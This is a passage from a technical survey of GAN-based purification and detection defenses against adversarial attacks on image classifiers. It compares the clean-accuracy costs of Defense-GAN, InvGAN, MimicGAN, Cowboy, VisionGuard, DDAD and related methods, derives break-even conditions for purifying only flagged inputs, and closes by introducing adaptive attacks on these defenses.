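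Using too few random starts lowered clean accuracy more than using too few steps. With two starts of 100 steps, the ordinary classifier scored 80.8% on clean MNIST images and the retrained one scored 86.2%. With ten starts of 25 steps, they scored 91.4% and 92.7%.

For the same total number of steps, using more starts also gave higher accuracy than using more steps per start. The retrained classifier reached 99.7% on clean MNIST images and 94.6% under attack with 20 starts of 100 steps, compared with 98.6% and 92.1% with 10 starts of 200 steps.

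### Why more steps can hurt

On MNIST, accuracy under attack peaked at 400 steps and then fell, because a closer fit to the attacked image also reproduces more of the perturbation.

The linear generator $G(z)=Az$ shows how this can happen gradually. Suppose the columns of $A$ are perpendicular but have different lengths $\sigma_i$, and the search starts from $z=0$ with step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps, the output contains this fraction of the input's component along column $i$:

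$$1-(1-2\eta\sigma_i^2)^t.$$

If $2\eta\sigma_i^2=0.05$, the search recovers over 99% of that component within 100 steps. If $2\eta\sigma_i^2=0.001$, it recovers 10% after 100 steps, 33% after 400 and 80% after 1,600. Presumably, a digit's broad shape lies mostly along the fast directions and much of the perturbation along the slow ones. If so, stopping early filters out much of the perturbation, but also any clean detail in the slow directions.

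The Fashion-MNIST results don't show a clear peak. The retrained classifier's accuracy under attack fell slightly after 800 steps, but by less than the variation reported for the 1,600-step result. The ordinary classifier was most accurate under attack at 1,600 steps, at 49.5%.

### How much retraining repairs

With a single start of 100 steps, retraining recovered 6 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 28 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains were about 17% of the accuracy lost on MNIST and 75% on Fashion-MNIST, again using the best undefended score as a stand-in.

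At the usual setting, the same calculation gives 57% for MNIST and 79% for Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST share is unreliable because the total loss is under 3 points. For 100 steps and ten starts, the paper reports the retrained classifier's accuracy as 97.3% in one set of results and 98.1% in another, so differences of a point mean little.

The share of lost accuracy that retraining recovered on Fashion-MNIST is probably too high, because from 400 steps onward the retrained classifier was more accurate than every undefended one in the paper. At 1,600 steps, retraining would have recovered more than twice the accuracy that was lost. Projection might make images of clothes easier for a small network to classify, but this hasn't been independently tested. Until it is, the ordinary classifier's figures are a safer guide to how much accuracy an existing system would lose by adding Defense-GAN.

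### Faces and photographs

*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) measured clean accuracy on harder images while testing InvGAN, a successor to Defense-GAN. InvGAN trains an encoder to invert an already trained generator, then starts the search from the encoder's latent code. Two of the researchers had also built Defense-GAN, so the comparison is not independent, but they knew how to run the older system. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

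| Dataset | No purification | Defense-GAN | InvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92 | 81 | 88 |
| CelebA | 97 | 89 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 44 | 66 |

The 11-point loss on Fashion-MNIST is close to the original paper's estimate. On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN reduced clean accuracy from 95% to 44%. PixelDefend, which keeps its output close to the input, reportedly had 85% clean accuracy on the same dataset, though with a different classifier.

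On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN removed attacks computed on the classifier alone. Its accuracy was 43% under FGSM and 44% under Carlini-Wagner, almost the same as on clean images, so nearly all its mistakes came from the reconstruction rather than from any remaining perturbation.

Whether purifying every image is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Without purification, accuracy under FGSM was 16% on CIFAR-10. If every mistake does equal harm and attackers ignore the purifier, projecting every image reduces total mistakes only when more than about 65% of inputs are attacks. With InvGAN, the threshold is about 40%. For Defense-GAN on CelebA, it is about 9%, because projection lowers clean accuracy much less there and undefended accuracy under attack is only 5%.

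Other groups also found poor results on CIFAR-10, but they tested attacked images. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* noted only that Defense-GAN "was not shown to be effective on CIFAR-10", which is weaker than a finding that it fails. Hwang and colleagues later measured low scores on CIFAR-10 under attack, which made it more likely that Defense-GAN does fail there.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, provide stronger evidence. They used Carlini-Wagner to attack images that their classifier had labeled correctly, then ran Defense-GAN on those that a detector caught. Defense-GAN restored the right label for 92% to 93% of the MNIST images but only 21% of the CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were too faint to see, so the low CIFAR-10 figure is probably due to poor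 reconstruction. In their examples, a person can't recognize the reconstructed objects.

### Is the generator or the search to blame?

Both the generator and the search for a latent code contribute to the loss. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of finding a latent code on CIFAR-10 with a simpler generator. Accuracy on the reconstructions was 44% with plain gradient descent and 59% with a single pass through InvGAN's encoder. Adding 200 descent steps after the encoder left accuracy at 59%. The generator was the same in each case, so it could already produce more recognizable images than plain descent found.

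Plain descent had the lowest mean squared error of all the methods, 0.03 compared with 0.10 for the encoder, so it had not simply stalled, as it often does on MNIST with one start. The images it found were closer to the inputs in pixel values but less recognizable to the classifier.

Plain descent may do worse than the encoder because nothing keeps its codes typical of those used in training. The search can reach unusual codes whose images match the input's colors without forming a realistic object. The encoder, by contrast, learned only from images generated from typical codes. In a separate test, removing the discriminator and the other extra terms from the encoder's training lowered accuracy only from 62.5% to 60.3%, so those terms explain little of its advantage.

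The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that pixel error is a poor predictor of how many labels a defense restores. Defense-GAN's mean squared error was about 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on MNIST, even though it restored far fewer labels on CIFAR-10. A digit can stay recognizable despite many wrong pixel values because its strokes stand out from the background, unlike a cat in a small photograph.

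With a better search, InvGAN recovered 22 of the 51 points of clean accuracy that Defense-GAN lost on CIFAR-10, which still leaves a loss of 29 points. Lin and colleagues say their encoder almost perfectly inverts images that the generator produced, so the remaining errors on real photographs probably come mostly from images that the generator can't produce. Some may occur because the classifier wasn't trained on reconstructions, and retraining could fix those.

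Wang and colleagues suggest that a better generative model would help, and cite their image-to-image purifier, which restored 85% to 86% of the CIFAR-10 labels. But this purifier takes the whole image as input and needs no search, so its success doesn't show whether the generative model or the search was the bigger problem.

Projection can work on CIFAR-10. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) shows one example in which the search starts with an image of the wrong class and ends with one of the right class. The method estimates the attack along with the latent code, which may help, but one example isn't enough to establish how often it succeeds.

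### Clean images from another source

Even on digits, clean accuracy can fall sharply when images come from a different source than the GAN's training data. *MimicGAN* (2019) tests this with MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on MNIST labeled 81.6% of USPS digits correctly, but 61.7% after plain projection of the images onto the range of a GAN trained on MNIST. With the datasets swapped, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 48.2%.

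These unattacked images differed from the training data in ordinary ways, such as scale and slant, and projection replaced them with digits more like those the GAN was trained on. A defender who tested Defense-GAN only on MNIST would expect to lose 1 to 3 points of accuracy rather than 20.

MimicGAN avoids this loss by fitting a small extra network to the difference between the generator's images and the incoming ones. With it, accuracy was 83.7% and 63.3%, slightly better than with no projection. But the extra network needs several images with a similar distortion, because it can't separate the distortion from the content in a single image.

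### Measuring the cost fairly

The basic test is to run the same clean images through the same trained classifier with and without the purifier. Published tables can give the false impression that researchers have done this. Tables by Hwang and colleagues and by Li and Ji include a column headed "No Attack", but it gives the accuracy of the undefended classifier, so it doesn't show how the purifier affects clean images.

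Results from different classifiers are not comparable. When Li and Ji ran Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10 under three direct attacks, accuracy was 46% to 52% with one classifier and 20% to 34% with another. If a defender retrains the classifier on reconstructions, the results should include both the original and the retrained classifier, because they are different systems.

Using the same images also makes small losses easier to measure. Suppose that, on 10,000 images, purification changes 3% of predictions from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Counting both kinds of change also reveals errors that purification introduces even when overall accuracy stays the same, as it would if 5% of predictions became wrong and another 5% became right.

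*MimicGAN* is a good example of how to compare defenses. In its Fashion-MNIST experiment, every defense used the same classifier and the same GANs. The researchers trained three GANs on different random subsets of the data, and Defense-GAN's accuracy under attacks on the classifier varied by 1 to 3 points depending on which GAN it used. They chose MimicGAN's settings using a separate set of 100 images.

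But they tested only 500 images and did not report clean accuracy after projection, so their results allow only a rough check. The undefended classifier scored 91.5% on clean images, and Defense-GAN scored 78.9% under DeepFool, the attack it handled best. If Defense-GAN scored at least 78.9% on clean images, projection lowered accuracy by no more than about 13 points, which fits the other estimates for this dataset.

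The defender also has to choose the settings before knowing the attack and use them for both clean and attacked images. On MNIST with ten starts, a paper could report 99.6% clean accuracy from 1,600 steps and 93.3% robust accuracy from 400 steps, but no single setting achieved both. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps $L$ and the number of starts $R$ may be hard to choose without knowledge of the attack. Choosing them for clean accuracy alone would favor a search that also reproduces the perturbation. It is better to tune them on clean images and a few known attacks, then test on new images and different attacks.

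The loss should also be reported for each class, because all the clean accuracies above are averages. If a purifier turns 30% of Fashion-MNIST shirts into T-shirts and doesn't affect the other nine classes, average accuracy falls by at most 3 points, because the classes are equally common. If shirts made up only 1% of the images, it would fall by at most 0.3 points, even though the classifier would still get nearly a third of the shirts wrong. A table of the damaged images' labels before and after purification would make such a failure obvious.

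## Transforming only flagged inputs

A system can avoid most of the damage to clean images by purifying only the inputs that look attacked. A detector checks every input, and flagged images go through the purifier before reaching the classifier. The other images go straight to the classifier. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

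Transforming only flagged inputs limits the loss of clean accuracy to the detector's false positive rate. A detector that flags 2% of clean images can lower clean accuracy by at most 2 points, even if the classifier mislabels every image the purifier transforms. Transforming every input with Defense-GAN lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 51 points. However, any attack the detector misses reaches the classifier unchanged.

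### Signals of an attack

Defense-GAN computes one possible signal anyway. Its search ends with a latent code $z^*$, and the distance that remains shows how far the input lies from the generator's range. Samangouei and colleagues flag an input when

$$\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2>\theta.$$

They tested this rule on clean images and FGSM versions of them, and plotted ROC curves, which show how the detection rate and false positive rate change as the threshold $\theta$ moves. More descent steps improved detection, and the number of random starts mattered a great deal. A failed search leaves a clean image far from its reconstruction, so the rule mistakes it for an attack. Extra starts make failed searches less likely and so reduce false positives. The rule detected very small perturbations poorly when the false positive rate was kept low.

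The linear generator shows why small perturbations are hard to detect from reconstruction error. If an attack changes every MNIST pixel by $\epsilon$ in a random pattern, about 87% of the perturbation's squared length lies outside the generator's 100-dimensional range, which adds roughly $0.87\epsilon^2$ to the mean squared error. This is 0.079 for $\epsilon=0.3$ and 0.009 for $\epsilon=0.1$. Defense-GAN's ordinary reconstruction error on MNIST is about 0.013, so only the larger attack stands out. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 adds about 0.001 to an ordinary error of about 0.010.

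This signal is also slow. It needs the full search on every input, so flagging by reconstruction error saves accuracy but no time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation*, raise the same objection to reconstruction error. Images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack are very likely to have reconstruction errors similar to those of normal images, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many normal images.

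VisionGuard, the detector by Kantaros and colleagues, looks for an unstable prediction instead. It compresses the image lightly as a JPEG, at a quality setting of 92%, and runs the classifier on both versions. If $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are the two lists of class probabilities, it flags the input when

$$\min\big(D_{KL}(g(x),g(x')),\;D_{KL}(g(x'),g(x))\big)\ge\tau.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the lists agree and grows as they become more different. Mild compression usually leaves a clean image's label unchanged, but it often disrupts an adversarial perturbation more easily.

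The table shows VisionGuard's results as the area under the ROC curve, in percent. This is the chance that VisionGuard rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, size 0.01 | 61.6 | 84.1 | 89.7 |
| FGSM, size 0.2 | 57.1 | 76.9 | 99.8 |
| PGD, size 0.01 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
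| PGD, size 0.04 | 79.8 | 89.2 | 98.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, three settings | 94.7 to 96.3 | 84.8 to 87.2 | 85.6 to 97.9 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, larger perturbations were harder to detect. A larger perturbation probably pushes the image well inside the wrong class, where slight compression no longer changes the prediction. Reconstruction error is worse at detecting small perturbations, so the two signals might work well together.

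Kantaros and colleagues count clean images that the classifier already gets wrong among the inputs a detector should flag. This is reasonable for a system that purifies flagged images, because purification can't lower accuracy on an image that is already misclassified. But their false positive rates therefore leave out misclassified clean images. Their detector, VisionGuard, had trouble telling clean images from images with random noise (45% to 55%), which is desirable because harmless changes, such as those from a dusty lens, shouldn't trigger it. VisionGuard takes 0.08 seconds to check an ImageNet photograph.

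Other detectors never consult the classifier. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, rely on statistical regularities of natural images. They subtract from each pixel the average of its 7×7 neighborhood and divide by the neighborhood's standard deviation:

$$\hat I(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+c},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In their example, the resulting values follow a bell-shaped distribution for the clean photograph, and attacks visibly distort it. Two numbers describe the shape of this distribution. Sixteen more describe the products of neighboring values in four directions. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, then classifies the 18 numbers as clean or attacked. It learned from only 1,000 clean images per dataset and their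 PGD versions.

This detector caught every FGSM and PGD image on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner images. Its false positive rates were 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.3%. The test included only attacks that changed the label, which may be easier to detect than failed ones.

*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) first uses a simple noise measurement to reject inputs with large perturbations. For the rest, it uses an encoder and a GAN generator to rebuild the image as a member of the class the classifier predicted, and a trained network measures how similar the rebuilt image is to the input. If an attacked image of a dog is labelled "cat", the generator tries to rebuild it as a cat, and the result no longer matches the input. Small perturbations, which are hard to detect from plain reconstruction error, make this mismatch more obvious because the input still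 looks exactly like a dog. However, the method will also flag any clean image that the generator rebuilds badly.

### Cowboy

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) presents Cowboy, a system that uses the discriminator, which Defense-GAN discards after training. Cowboy flags an image when the discriminator gives it a low score, then cleans the flagged image with both the generator and the discriminator. The GAN learns only from clean images, and the classifier needs no changes.

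In theory, this signal shouldn't be reliable. The discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN outputs $1/2$ for every image from the data distribution or the generator, and training does not determine its output for other images. Santhanam and Grnarova illustrate the second problem with a GAN trained on points from two normal distributions. Its discriminator gave high scores to regions that contained no data. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether attacked images land in low-scoring regions.

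The discriminator tended to score attacked images lower than clean ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, under all five attacks tested. Images from attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more tended to score lower. On SVHN under FGSM, the average scores of clean and attacked images differed even early in training, when the GAN was still poor at cleaning images.

The suggested threshold is the average score of images attacked with any convenient method, such as FGSM. This seems too lenient, because if the scores spread evenly around their average, half of the attacked images score above it and pass unflagged. Santhanam and Grnarova mention that a generalized average can move the threshold toward the highest attacked score, which catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. They show the score distributions but not the detection or false positive rates, so it is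 hard to tell how well a threshold could balance the two. Some clean CIFAR-10 images also received low scores, and a random sample of these tended to show odd patches and unnatural artifacts.

To clean a flagged image $x$, Cowboy searches for the latent code that minimizes

$$\frac{\|x-G(z)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log D(G(z)).$$

Santhanam and Grnarova derive the formula by treating two goals as independent events and multiplying their probabilities. The first is that the output is close to the input, which they model as a normal distribution around $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The second is that the output looks real, which has probability $D(G(z))$. The negative logarithm of the product is the formula above plus a constant.

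The setting $\sigma$ determines how much extra distance from the input the search accepts in exchange for a more realistic image. Raising the discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the second term by $\log 1.8\approx 0.59$, which offsets up to $1.18\sigma^2$ of extra squared distance. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the distance term dominates and Cowboy approaches Defense-GAN. As $\sigma$ grows, the input has less influence on the search, which may return any convincing image.

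The table gives percent accuracy on attacked images before and after 5,000 cleaning steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, and the momentum method (MIM) also carries over part of each step to the next. The virtual adversary method (VAM) searches for the direction in which the classifier's output probabilities change fastest.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
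|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| FGSM | 12 → 78 | 11 → 44 | 30 → 53 | 34 → 72 |
| PGD | 2 → 81 | 7 → 48 | 6 → 53 | 13 → 60 |
| BIM | 2 → 15 | 7 → 13 | 20 → 47 | 16 → 49 |
| MIM | 3 → 45 | 8 → 32 | 21 → 43 | 15 → 48 |
| VAM | 32 → 43 | 50 → 34 | 45 → 56 | 67 → 76 |

Cleaning usually raised accuracy, but left it far below the level on unattacked images. On MNIST, the easiest dataset, it raised accuracy under BIM only from 2% to 15%. BIM and PGD are nearly the same procedure, so the gap between 15% under BIM and 81% under PGD probably comes from the attacks' settings. On Fashion-MNIST under VAM, cleaning lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%, so a perfect detector would leave accuracy on those attacked images lower than a detector that flagged nothing.

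Santhanam and Grnarova also ran Defense-GAN on the same attacked images. Cowboy's added discriminator term raised accuracy over Defense-GAN by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on MNIST, 3 on SVHN and 2 on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, both Cowboy and Defense-GAN did much worse than Defense-GAN had in its original tests. Defense-GAN needed many random starts to do well on MNIST, and Cowboy's published algorithm uses only one, which could explain part of the difference.

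These results measure how cleaning affects attacked images, not how well the whole system performs. The cleaning test includes every attacked image, whether or not the discriminator would have flagged it, and there is no accuracy figure for unattacked images after cleaning.

### Where a flagged image goes

MagNet also has a detector, but it rejects flagged inputs, which lie far from the clean images, and transforms all the rest with an autoencoder. This makes sense if large perturbations can't be repaired, while small ones can be but are hard to detect. However, every clean image that passes the detector still goes through the autoencoder, so the detector doesn't protect clean accuracy. Clean images that the detector flags by mistake also get no label.

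Kherchouche and colleagues send unflagged images to the classifier unchanged, because a denoiser can blur images that didn't need it. Flagged images go through BM3D, a conventional filter that needs no training. BM3D stacks similar patches from around the image, applies a transform to the stack, sets the small coefficients to zero and reverses the transform. This keeps detail that recurs in several patches and removes most of a perturbation that differs from patch to patch.

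The cutoff for small coefficients determines how much BM3D removes, so a small neural network chooses the cutoff for each image. To train this network, Kherchouche and colleagues denoised PGD images with cutoffs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. For each image, they kept the correctly classified result that was most similar to the original.

Against 100-step PGD perturbations computed on the classifier alone, this system scored 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the undefended classifier's 98.5% and 69.2% on clean images. A stronger attack of 1,000 steps, which treated the denoiser as if it returned its input unchanged, reduced these scores to 69.6% and 34.8%. As described, the stronger attack was not designed to evade the detector.

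The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.0%, so clean accuracy there can't have fallen below 96.5%. That bound would hold even if Defense-GAN replaced BM3D.

FM-Defense, by Wang and colleagues, sorts inputs into three groups. It encodes each image with a VAE whose latent entries mostly control one visible property each, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. It then varies these properties one at a time and records how often the classifier keeps its original label. A normal 7 should remain a 7 when its strokes get thicker, but a perturbation made for one image may stop working when that image changes. Images whose labels are stable enough to meet the thresholds go to the classifier, those that fall slightly short go through a VAE-based purifier, and the system rejects the rest.

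Wang and colleagues report that they detect nearly 100% of adversarial examples and purify over 99% of the suspicious ones that are close to normal images. The second figure excludes rejected images, which are presumably the hardest to repair. They also acknowledge that thresholds strict enough for near-perfect detection flag many normal images. The purifier therefore has to handle many clean images as well as attacked ones. Their attackers know nothing about the detector or the purifier.

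*CorrGAN* (Haque, Budnik and Yang, 2022) corrects natural corruptions, such as fog, rather than attacks. When a detector rejects an image, a classifier identifies the type of corruption, and a GAN trained on that type produces a correction to add to the image. The training loss compares both the pixels and the object classifier's internal responses, much like the feature loss in some one-pass purifiers.

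On CIFAR-10, CorrGAN corrected up to 75.2% of the corrupted images that the classifier had misclassified. It beat Defense-GAN by more than 10 points on both corruptions, fog and changed brightness. The corruption classifier was 97.47% accurate, but it had only two types to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

However, Haque and colleagues assume that the images the classifier got wrong have already been identified. A transformation can't lower accuracy on those images, so the test doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by transforming correctly classified ones. In the tested version, a clean image flagged by mistake would also have to go to either the fog GAN or the brightness GAN, because the corruption classifier has no third option.

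### When flagging wins

Suppose a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. The detector flags a share $t$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the clean inputs. Accuracy on clean inputs is $a$ without the transformation and $b$ with it. Accuracy on attacked inputs is $u$ without it and $r$ with it. Transforming every input gives an overall accuracy of

$$A_{\text{all}}=(1-p)\,b+p\,r.$$

Transforming only flagged inputs gives

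$$A_{\text{flag}}=(1-p)\,[(1-f)\,a+f\,b]+p\,[t\,r+(1-t)\,u].$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that flagging wins when

$$(1-p)(1-f)(a-b)>p(1-t)(r-u).$$

The left side is the accuracy saved on clean images that the detector does not flag, and the right side is the accuracy lost on attacks that it misses.

For example, with the invented values $a=0.95$, $b=0.85$, $r=0.60$, $u=0$, $f=0.05$ and $t=0.90$, transforming only flagged inputs gives 94.1% accuracy if 1% of inputs are attacks, compared with 84.8% for transforming every input. The table also includes a system with no defense.

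| Share of attacks | No defense | Transform flagged inputs | Transform everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.05 | 94.10 | 84.75 |
| 10% | 85.50 | 90.45 | 82.50 |
| 50% | 47.50 | 74.25 | 72.50 |
| 90% | 9.50 | 58.05 | 62.50 |

Transforming every input is better only when attacks make up more than about 61% of inputs. If the detector catches nothing, for instance because attackers have learned to evade it, this threshold drops to about 14%.

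That last figure can mislead. With 1% attacks, a detector that never catches anything still "beats" transforming everything, but only because the system is then almost undefended and most inputs need no defense. A flagging system also has to beat doing nothing, which requires

$$p\,t\,(r-u)>(1-p)\,f\,(a-b).$$

In the example, this holds only when attacks exceed about 0.9% of inputs. At 1%, the whole defense adds 0.05 points of overall accuracy. Anyone who installs it at that attack rate must consider a mistake caused by an attacker worse than an ordinary one.

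If each mistake on an attacked image does $c$ times as much harm as one on a clean image, $p$ becomes $cp$ on the attack side of both conditions. With $c=10$, transforming only flagged inputs beats no defense once attacks exceed about 0.1% of inputs, and transforming every input is best above about 14%. So transforming every input may still make sense for a system that faces rare but very harmful attacks.

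The same reasoning helps to set the detector's threshold. Loosening it raises both $t$ and $f$, and the change pays off as long as

$$\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta f}>\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{p(r-u)}.$$

With 1% attacks and the numbers above, the right side is 16.5, so each extra percentage point of false positives must come with at least 16.5 extra points of detection. Kantaros and colleagues instead choose the point on the ROC curve closest to perfect detection with no false positives. This gives the two errors equal weight however rare attacks are, so it flags too many clean images when attacks are rare. Even with the illustrative detector, which seems good, about 85% of the flagged inputs would be clean.

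### DDAD: flagging whole batches

A measured example comes from Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, a paper later retitled *One Stone, Two Birds*. DDAD judges images in batches of 100. It compares each batch with a reference set of clean images, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2=s_{\text{ref}}+s_{\text{batch}}-2\,s_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the average similarity between two reference images, $s_{\text{batch}}$ the average between two images from the batch, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average between a reference image and a batch image. If both sets come from the same distribution, images resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. The similarity measure relies partly on the classifier's internal features, and Zhang and colleagues tune it to separate clean images from attacked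 ones as clearly as possible.

If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the whole batch goes to the classifier unchanged. Otherwise, a denoising network cleans every image. The denoiser was trained on attacked images with added random noise, and its loss combines the same discrepancy with a small label term. It is therefore partly tailored to its classifier, like the label-tuned GAN purifiers.

The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without the detector. The PGD attacks average their gradients to account for the denoiser's randomness.

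| System | Clean | PGD, $L_\infty$ limit 8/255 | PGD, $L_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise every batch | 85.1 | 71.8 | 85.0 |
| Denoise flagged batches | 94.2 | 67.5 | 84.4 |

Compared with transforming every input, using the detector raised clean accuracy by 9 points and lowered robust accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack by 4 points. On these figures, transforming only flagged inputs gives higher overall accuracy unless more than about 68% of inputs are adversarial, which is close to the illustrative break-even point. Under the weaker $L_2$ attack, the threshold is about 93%.

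But those batches were either entirely clean or entirely attacked. Zhang and colleagues also tested mixed batches, which are closer to what a public service would receive. When 10% of each batch was attacked, DDAD scored 91.2%. Denoising everything would have scored about 83.7%, based on the denoiser's separate scores on clean and attacked images. With 40% attacked, the two were practically equal, at 79.9% and 79.8%. With 50% attacked, denoising everything was slightly better, at 78.4% to DDAD's 77.8%. The break-even point therefore fell from 68% to between 40% and 50% in mixed batches.

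The 91.2% accuracy on batches with 10% attacked images is suspiciously high. Zhang and colleagues explain that the detector usually labels such a batch clean, so the attacked images reach the classifier untransformed. If the classifier scored 94.2% on the clean images, it must have scored about 65% on the attacked ones. A proper attack on an undefended classifier would leave almost none of them correctly classified.

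The published attack algorithm may explain this. At each step, it changes the images to increase the sum of the detector's discrepancy and the classification loss, which has a weight of only 0.01. An attacker trying to evade the detector would decrease the discrepancy instead. If the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, the attack tended to make the images easier to detect, and DDAD's reported robust accuracy is probably too high.

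DDAD's accuracy can collapse when it fails to flag attacked batches. On ImageNet, under PGD at 4/255, it scored 53.75% with a threshold of 0.025 but only 0.46% with a threshold of 0.030. Clean accuracy was 78.61% at both settings, so testing only on clean images would not reveal the problem.

This sudden collapse also weakens the theory behind DDAD. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error on attacked images}\le\text{error on clean images}+d_1,$$

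where $d_1$ measures how easily some test could tell the two distributions apart. They argue that an attacker who makes attacked images look statistically clean, to evade the detector, must therefore do less damage. But DDAD measures the MMD rather than $d_1$, and a batch can have a small MMD while $d_1$ is large. On ImageNet, the batches that passed the looser threshold had a discrepancy of less than 0.03, and the classifier got almost every image in them wrong.

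Batches also work poorly when attacks are rare, which is when flagging is most attractive. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a batch of 100 typically contains one attacked image, which will barely change the batch's statistics. Smaller batches don't help, because Zhang and colleagues found that performance was stable only with about 100 images or more. A service that receives one image at a time would also have to hold it in a queue until enough others arrive. DDAD is better suited to another of their proposals, cleaning a dataset before training on it.

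### Which clean images get flagged

The break-even formula assumes that transforming falsely flagged images lowers accuracy on them by $a-b$, the average drop for clean images. That is unlikely when the detector uses reconstruction error, because it flags the images farthest from the generator's range, and projection changes those images the most.

In the two-pixel example, projection repairs the attacked image $(1.2,0.8)$, which lies about 0.28 from the range, but destroys the legitimate image $(1,-1)$, which lies about 1.41 from it. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the legitimate image. A threshold of 0.5 would get both images wrong, letting the attacked image through unchanged and destroying the legitimate one.

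Real datasets offer indirect evidence. A detector based on reconstruction error would probably flag many of the USPS digits that were damaged by projection with an MNIST-trained GAN. Cowboy's discriminator gave low scores to clean CIFAR-10 images with unusual patches, which a generator may also reproduce poorly. Neither Samangouei and colleagues nor Santhanam and Grnarova report accuracy on falsely flagged images before and after purification, so the size of the effect is unknown.

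Including it in the formula is easy. Let $a_f$ and $b_f$ be the accuracy on falsely flagged images without and with the transformation. Flagging then beats transforming everything when

$$(1-p)\,[(a-b)-f(a_f-b_f)]>p(1-t)(r-u).$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $a_f=0.90$ and $b_f=0.30$. Transforming the 5% of clean images that the detector flags now lowers clean accuracy by 3 points instead of half a point. When 1% of inputs are attacks, overall accuracy falls from 94.1% to 91.6%, still well above the 84.8% from transforming everything. The attack share above which transforming everything beats flagging falls only slightly, from 61% to 54%. But flagging now beats having no defense only when attacks exceed 5.3% of inputs, up from 0.9%. Unusual false positives therefore mainly strengthen the case for transforming nothing and do little for the case for transforming everything.

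The average also doesn't show which users lose accuracy. If the flagged images come mostly from one source, such as a camera with an odd color balance, the classifier may lose most of its accuracy for users of that source and none for everyone else.

A similar problem affects the attacks that the detector misses. Detectors that use reconstruction error miss small perturbations, and purifiers repair those best, as Defense-GAN's results on Fashion-MNIST showed. If purification would have repaired 90% of the missed attacks in the illustration instead of 60%, the original break-even point falls from 61% to 51%.

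Other signals flag different clean images. VisionGuard should mostly flag images near a boundary between classes, where the classifier is unsure. The classifier would mislabel many of these anyway, so purifying them loses fewer correct labels. The image statistics that Kherchouche and colleagues use probably flag photographs with unusual noise or texture, which may have little to do with how well a GAN can reproduce them. A defender who purifies by projection should therefore prefer a signal that does not depend on the same generator, even if reconstruction error detects attacks equally well. The defender can compare two signals by purifying the clean images that each one flags and counting how many correct labels are lost.

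## Attackers who know the defense

Most robust accuracies in the earlier sections were measured against attacks computed on the classifier alone, or against attacks on the whole system that failed for technical reasons. Adaptive attacks undid most of the robustness reported for APE-GAN, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and MagNet.

### When the gradient passes straight through

APE-GAN is the easiest to attack because its generator is an ordinary network in front of the classifier. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) treated the generator and classifier as one deeper network and ran their usual attack on it, which always produced the label they wanted.

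That success rate means little by itself, because the attack has no size limit and a large enough change can turn any image into another. The perturbation's size is more informative. Its average $L_2$ length on MNIST was 2.17 with APE-GAN and 2.04 without, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.72 with APE-GAN and 0.43 without. Both CIFAR-10 lengths are small compared with the 1.74 that results from changing every value by 8/255. Shen and colleagues had reported accuracies of 98.5% and 69.5% on the two datasets against the $L_2$ version of this attack.

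The generator even made the perturbations worse. On average, its output images were about 35% farther from the originals than the attacked images were. Faint lines that the attack had added became more pronounced.

### Hidden gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN look harder to attack because each runs a long search before classification. An attacker who differentiates through the search gets gradients that vanish, explode or point in useless directions.

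Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call such gradients "obfuscated" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

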